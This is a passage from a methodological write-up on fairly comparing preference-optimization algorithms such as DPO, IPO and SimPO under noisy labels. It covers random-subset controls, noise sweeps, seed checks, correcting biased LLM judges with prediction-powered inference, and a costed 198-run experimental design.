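The main comparison is to train every algorithm on the original data, on cleaned data, and on a random subset of the original data with as many pairs as the cleaned data. If the ranking changes on the cleaned data but not on the random subset, the change is due to which pairs the cleaning removed. If it changes on both, the reason may be that the algorithms differ in how much data they need.

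The size of the training set alone can change scores by as much as the gaps between algorithms. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of the training data raised the accuracy of reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF by 2.4% to 4.7%. Removing a quarter of the pairs undoes about 0.4 of a doubling, which would lower accuracy by 1% to 2%. When Shen and colleagues tested whether pairs with dissimilar responses make better training data, they used a random sample of the same size as a control. For models with at least a billion parameters, the random sample did about as well.

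This step triples the number of training runs. One random subset may be unrepresentative by chance, so drawing a new one for each run is safer. Comparing against a random subset also can't separate the effect of wrong labels from that of weak prompts, because most cleaning methods remove both. To isolate the effect of the labels, experts could relabel a few thousand pairs, and the researcher could train each algorithm on those pairs twice, once with the old labels and once with the new ones. Relabeling is slow and limits the test to a small dataset, but only the labels would differ between the two runs.

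It takes more evidence to show a reversal than to show a lead. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of an algorithm's score across runs that differ only in the random seed, and $k$ the number of runs for each algorithm on each version of the data. Then

$$\text{SE(gap)} = s\sqrt{2/k}, \qquad \text{SE(change in gap)} = 2s/\sqrt{k}$$

where SE is the standard error. With $s$ = 1 point and three runs, a gap between two algorithms has to exceed about 2.3 points to be significant at the 95% level. The change in that gap between original and cleaned data has to exceed about 2.7.

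### Other datasets and larger models

Algorithm rankings on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback are almost unrelated even before cleaning, so comparing algorithms requires at least two datasets. The datasets should have different labellers, because a bias shared by both could produce the same wrong ranking twice.

Model size matters too. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K word problems. SimPO, a relative of DPO, divides each response's log-probability by its length and needs no reference model.

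| Accuracy | Fine-tuning only | IPO | KTO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 54.4% | 52.2% | 51.2% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 76.4% | 81.4% | 80.2% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

Nine of the ten pairs of methods change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.8. Li trained the larger model with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, but LoRA made little difference in a check at 3 billion parameters. Neighbouring methods at 7 billion parameters may be in the wrong order by chance, but SimPO's move from 16 points behind fine-tuning to 9 points ahead is too large to be due to chance.

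The benefit of cleaning also depends on the model. When Yeh and Li trained four other base models with DPO, removing the pairs that most of their committee opposed lowered the average reward in 5 of 16 cases, but in none of the four cases for Llama3-8B. Because running the whole protocol on large models takes a lot of compute, a reasonable compromise is to run it on a small model and repeat only the comparison of original and cleaned data at the size developers will use.

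### Noise sweeps

A noise sweep retrains each algorithm with different fractions of the labels flipped, to find the fraction at which one algorithm overtakes another. The sweep should start from the cleaned data, because some flips in the original data would land on labels that are already wrong.

Random flips are not enough. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the margin that DPO aims for on a pair as

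$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the share of labels, errors included, that would favour the first response. Suppose 80% of people prefer a short response to a long one. With accurate labels DPO aims for a margin of 1.39 in favour of the short response. Flipping 30% of labels at random lowers $q$ to 62% and the margin to 0.49, so DPO still learns the right preference. But if a length bias turns half of the labels for the short response into labels for the long one, $q$ drops to 40% and the margin to −0.41. DPO now learns to prefer the long response.

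A sweep should therefore include structured errors at the same noise rates as the random flips. To imitate a length bias, the researcher can flip labels only where the shorter response won, until the required share of all labels is wrong. For more natural errors, the researcher can take labels from a small language model, like the supervisors in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, and mix them with the cleaned labels to set the noise rate.

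A sweep over error types and noise rates needs a full set of runs for each combination. It also covers only the biases the researcher thought of, and it counts errors relative to cleaned labels that may themselves be wrong.

### Equal tuning and real seeds

To tune algorithms equally, researchers should give each one the same number of trials, not the same $\beta$. The best $\beta$ can change with label quality, so they should tune each algorithm separately on the original and cleaned data.

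Tuning must use scores from prompts outside the final test. Yeh and Li broke this rule for some cleaning methods when they tried removing or flipping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result. If four scores differ only by luck, the best is on average about one standard deviation above the true value. With 24 trials the excess is about two standard deviations, so an algorithm can outrank its rivals just because it got more trials.

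Running several seeds protects against luck only if the seeds change the training. Li found that the software shuffling the training data ignored the chosen seed. DPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model had scored exactly 51.18% three times, which looked like perfect stability but was one lucky run repeated. After the fix, it averaged 49.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.61. Comparing the losses of two seeds would catch this bug in minutes. However, extra seeds multiply the compute needed for everything else, and three seeds can still miss a rare collapse.

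### Tests that do not use the annotators' labels

If the same annotators label both the training data and the test data, an algorithm can score higher by learning the annotators' mistakes. Researchers can avoid this with almost no effort by testing on mathematical problems and programming tasks, because a computer can check the answers.

The ranking can still depend on the rule for checking answers. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO leads fine-tuning by 9.4 points under a strict rule that requires the answer in a set format. Under a looser rule, Li reports, SimPO scores 4.9 points lower and fine-tuning 3.9 points higher, which cuts the lead to about 0.6 points. Much of the original lead came from formatting, which matters to some users but is not mathematical ability.

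Checkable tasks also cover only a narrow part of what assistants do, and they can fail to show which algorithm is better. Li tested five methods on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, and their scores differed by at most 0.54 points, while chance alone can move each score by 1.2 points.

Standard benchmarks are still useful for detecting misleading win rates. Oh and colleagues trained models on the verdicts of DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, and also used it to judge them. Some models won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting point, which would have ranked them among the best in the experiment by win rate alone, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

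For open-ended prompts, somebody has to read the responses. The most trustworthy labels come from experts who judge a random sample without knowing which algorithm produced each response. These experts need the options "both are good" and "both are bad", because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, annotators without such an option can only choose arbitrarily between two harmful responses. Suppose algorithm A wins 30% of comparisons, B wins 20%, and both fail on the other 50%. If annotators had to pick a winner every time, A's win rate would be about 55%, which would hide the fact that neither model is fit for use.

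When annotators genuinely disagree, an algorithm's overall win rate can depend on who took part. If algorithm A beats algorithm B in 60% of comparisons in one group of annotators and 35% in another, it wins 52.5% overall when the first group supplies 70% of the votes, and 47.5% when each supplies half. Reporting each group separately shows the disagreement but requires many more votes. The groups a researcher can identify, such as countries or age bands, also may not be the ones that differ in values.

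Experts are expensive, so a language model will usually judge most of the responses. The judge should not come from the same model family that labelled or cleaned the training data. In PrefCleanBench, GPT-4o was one of the data cleaners and also judged the responses for the win-tie rates. Yeh and Li compared its judgments with human verdicts on 50 comparisons and found high agreement, but 50 is too few to rule out a moderate shared bias. Models from different companies may also share biases, because they learn from much of the same text.

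### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

Even an LLM judge that agrees with people most of the time can produce false findings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between equally good systems, where a sound test should report a difference 5% of the time. In one case with yes-or-no scores, the false finding rate was about 37%, even though the judge had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81, and researchers often call values above 0.8 "almost perfect". On five-point ratings, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant.

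Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels to estimate that bias and subtract it. The judge scores many prompts, and people score a small random sample that the judge scores too. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar J_N + \big(\bar H_n - \bar J_n\big)$$

Here $\bar J_N$ is the judge's average score on the $N$ prompts that only the judge scored, and $\bar H_n$ and $\bar J_n$ are the human and judge average scores on the $n$ prompts that both scored.

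Suppose the judge gives algorithm A a win rate of 58% against B on 5,000 prompts. On another 500 prompts from the same source, the judge gives A 57% and people give it 51%. The judge overstates A's win rate by 6 points, so the corrected win rate is 58 − 6 = 52%.

The standard error combines the uncertainty of the two parts:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_J^2}{N} + \frac{s_{H-J}^2}{n}}$$

In this formula, $s_J^2$ is the variance of the judge's verdicts and $s_{H-J}^2$ is the variance of the difference between the human and judge verdicts on a prompt. Counting a win for A as 1 and a loss as 0, the judge's variance is 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.244. If people and the judge disagree on 20% of the shared prompts, the variance of the difference is 0.20 − 0.06², or about 0.196. The judge's variance contributes a standard error of 0.7 points and the variance of the difference contributes 2.0. The combined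 standard error is 2.1 points, so the corrected win rate is 52% plus or minus 4.1 points. The judge's uncorrected win rate, 58% plus or minus 1.4 points, had looked like a clear win for A.

The 500 shared prompts account for 89% of the variance. Having the judge score 50,000 prompts instead of 5,000 would narrow the margin only from 4.1 to 3.9 points, while doubling the human labels would narrow it to 3.1.

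| | Win rate for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 prompts | 58% | ±1.4 |
| People alone, 500 prompts | 51% | ±4.4 |
| Corrected | 52% | ±4.1 |
| Corrected, with power tuning | 51.6% | ±3.6 |

Power tuning, in the last row, gives the judge a weight between 0 and 1 according to how well its verdicts track people's. Arawjo expresses the benefit as an effective number of human labels:

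$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1 - n/N_{\text{total}})}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, and $N_{\text{total}}$ includes the shared prompts. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.36, and the 500 human labels do the work of about 750. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

Model judges of preferences may often fall below that floor. In the DPO paper, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time. When wins are split about evenly, that corresponds to a $\rho^2$ of only 0.12 to 0.16, so adding GPT-4's judgments would make 500 human labels as informative as at most 590. People agreed with one another no more often, so the low agreement isn't mainly due to errors by GPT-4. When people's preferences vary this much, most of the information has to come from human labels.

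Gains in practice have been modest too. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports that, on one set of tasks, earlier versions of the method produced intervals 93% as wide as those from human labels alone. Its own version produced intervals 85% as wide, about the same improvement as collecting 38% more human labels. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) ranked models using human-quality answers for 5% of the questions. The corrected rankings still contained mistakes, with a correlation to the true ranking of 0.77 on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 0.79 on Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics questions.

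The correction can still change the result of a comparison. In a demonstration with artificial data, Arawjo built a judge that favours longer text and two versions of a feedback tool. The better version writes shorter text. The judge's scores on 60 items showed no difference between the two. After correction with 15 human scores for each version, the better one led by 1.43 points out of 25, close to the 1.5-point lead built into the data.

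Several mistakes can undo the method:

- Choosing the shared prompts by hand. If people see only the cases where the judge was unsure, its errors there don't represent the rest. Most versions also assume that earlier votes don't influence which comparison comes next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops one for rankings where they do.
- Improving the judge's instructions on the shared prompts. The judge then does better there than elsewhere, and the correction comes out too small.
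- Borrowing the correction from another pair of algorithms. A judge that favours length is generous only to algorithms with long responses. Xia and colleagues note that the method assumes responses from the same source throughout. Their own training method reweights the human-labelled responses when the sources differ.
- Using very few labels. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) acknowledges that the guarantees hold only as samples grow large. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per condition and gives no results below 15.

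Nor does the correction remove biases that the human raters share. If they favour confident answers, the corrected ranking will too.

### What to report

To compare two algorithms, it is better to subtract their scores on each prompt and report an interval for the average difference than to give each algorithm its own error bar. Some prompts are harder than others for every model, which widens the separate error bars but doesn't affect the comparison. The interval must also include the variation between training runs, because otherwise it supports a conclusion only about the particular models trained, not about the algorithms.

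Arawjo warns against using bootstrap confidence intervals for samples under 100 items. These intervals are computed by resampling the results many times, and they tend to be too narrow when the sample is that small. He also suggests putting algorithms in the same band when the data don't show which is better.

The probability that each algorithm ranks first is easier to understand than a set of intervals. Suppose three algorithms score 61.0, 60.4 and 58.0, each with an independent standard error of 1 point. If those errors are roughly normal, their chances of being the best are about 66%, 33% and less than 1%. A table with only the top score in bold would hide the one-in-three chance that the runner-up is better.

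Kendall's tau summarizes how well the ranking of algorithms holds across versions of the data, datasets and judges. It suits benchmarks with many algorithms. With three algorithms, tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, and two unrelated rankings agree perfectly one time in six. The three pairwise gaps in performance and their uncertainty intervals are then more informative.

From the noise sweep, the researcher should report the range over which a claimed win holds. Here is an invented example for a new algorithm, with a margin of 1.5 points on each figure:

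| Random flips (illustrative) | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over DPO, in points | −1.2 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

These results support the claim that the algorithm beats DPO when 20% to 30% of labels are randomly flipped, but not the general claim that it "outperforms DPO". A second row of results for structured errors might narrow the supported claim further.

### A design with 198 training runs

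A small research group could compare DPO, IPO and a new algorithm on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback by starting every run from the same published instruction-tuned model, so that label errors affect the models only through preference training.

| Part | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on original and cleaned data | 3 algorithms × 2 datasets × 2 versions × 6 settings | 72 |
| Original, cleaned and random subset | 3 algorithms × 2 datasets × 3 versions × 3 seeds | 54 |
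| Retuning $\beta$ for the noise sweep | 3 algorithms × 4 noise conditions × 3 values | 36 |
| Noise sweep on one dataset | 3 algorithms × 4 noise conditions × 3 seeds | 36 |
| Total | | 198 |

The four noise conditions are random flips and length-biased errors, each at 15% and 30%. The runs on cleaned data serve as the zero-noise point. The runs on random subsets use the settings chosen for the original data.

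If each run takes six GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter model, the whole design takes about 1,200 GPU-hours, which costs about $3,600 at Li's assumed rate of $3 an hour. Li completed about 240 runs for roughly $705, using smaller models and less data.

Human labels may cost as much as the computing. Comparing each pair of algorithms on 200 prompts, on both datasets and with both original and cleaned data, takes 2,400 judgments, or 120 hours of work at three minutes each. If an automated judge scores 2,000 prompts per comparison and agrees with people 80% of the time, each corrected win rate would have a margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points would take at least eight times as many human labels.

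This design can show that a new algorithm is clearly better, that its lead depends on bad labels, or that the data can't distinguish it from DPO. It can't rank algorithms whose win rates differ by a point or two, and neither can most papers that claim to.

### How recent papers compare

Researchers already follow parts of this protocol. *PLC-DPO* (2026) introduces an algorithm that corrects suspect labels and compares it with DPO, cDPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO, ROPO and several others. Its experiments cover several base models and datasets, with flipped labels and other faults deliberately added to the data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the new algorithm won 56.75% and 61.25% of comparisons with DPO in two of the results. A 56.75% win rate would be strong evidence on 1,000 prompts, where the margin of error is 3 points, but weak evidence on 100, where it is nearly 10. Even with 1,000 prompts,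 any bias in the judge would remain unless human labels were used to correct it.

Some researchers need an algorithm only as a tool. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on two tasks that involve writing Amazon reviews, and scored the output by its overlap with reference texts. No alternative was consistently better, and the researchers kept DPO. That is a sensible default for their purpose, though overlap is a crude measure of quality. The paper's results also include a small reversal unrelated to wrong labels. On one overlap score, DPO beat a method called CoPE by 0.360 to 0.333 when the rejected responses were other users' reviews, but lost by 0.332 to 0.341 when a language model wrote them.

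Li comes closer to the protocol on seeds and statistics, training 20 variants of DPO, including the original, with five seeds each at 1.5 billion parameters. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than plain DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. But all the variants ran on default settings, and Li's estimate of an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain is hard to believe when ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not significant. The experiment shows that large gains from changing the loss are rare on this task, but it can't rule out gains of two or three points, and it did not vary label quality.

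Many papers in the field omit basic statistics. Arawjo cites a survey which found that only 16% of more than 400 papers on benchmarks reported any.

### Objections to the protocol

A group that trains a 70-billion-parameter model can't repeat the training 198 times, and requiring this of everyone would favour rich laboratories. But most algorithm papers use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and some of the checks need few resources. Three seeds each for the new algorithm and for DPO take six runs. A few hundred randomly chosen human labels show whether the judge is biased. Anyone who already trains on cleaned data needs only one more set of runs to compare it with a random subset. The noise sweep can wait unless the paper claims robustness to bad labels.

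A deeper objection is that cleaning imposes one set of values. When researchers remove labels that conflict with the predictions of a committee of reward models, they may remove a minority's preferences along with the mistakes, and the algorithm that best fits the majority will then look more accurate. This is a serious worry because most of the disagreement found in the audit of Anthropic-HH concerned taste and criteria. Researchers can partly address it by treating cleaned data as one condition among several and never as the truth. Where a dataset records who gave each judgment, as PRISM does, they can also check whether cleaning removes more of some people's labels than of others'. Removing only the labels that experts with different outlooks agree are mistakes would protect minorities better, but it would leave more noise and make any effect of cleaning harder to detect.

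Other critics would skip the cleaning. Developers will train on imperfect labels, so the algorithm that performs best on perfect labels may be the wrong choice. The robot experiments support this argument, since MRN fell behind PEBBLE once some labels were flipped. For a developer choosing an algorithm for a particular noisy dataset, the ranking that matters is the one on the original data, and cleaning only helps to explain it.

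This argument justifies noisy training data but not a noisy test, because a developer who trains on bad labels still wants a model that gives good answers. It also depends on the noise in a public dataset resembling the noise in the developer's own data. Anthropic-HH contains the errors of people who compared chatbot responses in or before 2022, and a company that now labels its data with a language model will have different errors. The most realistic test would be to train on a sample of the company's own labels and ask experts to judge the results.
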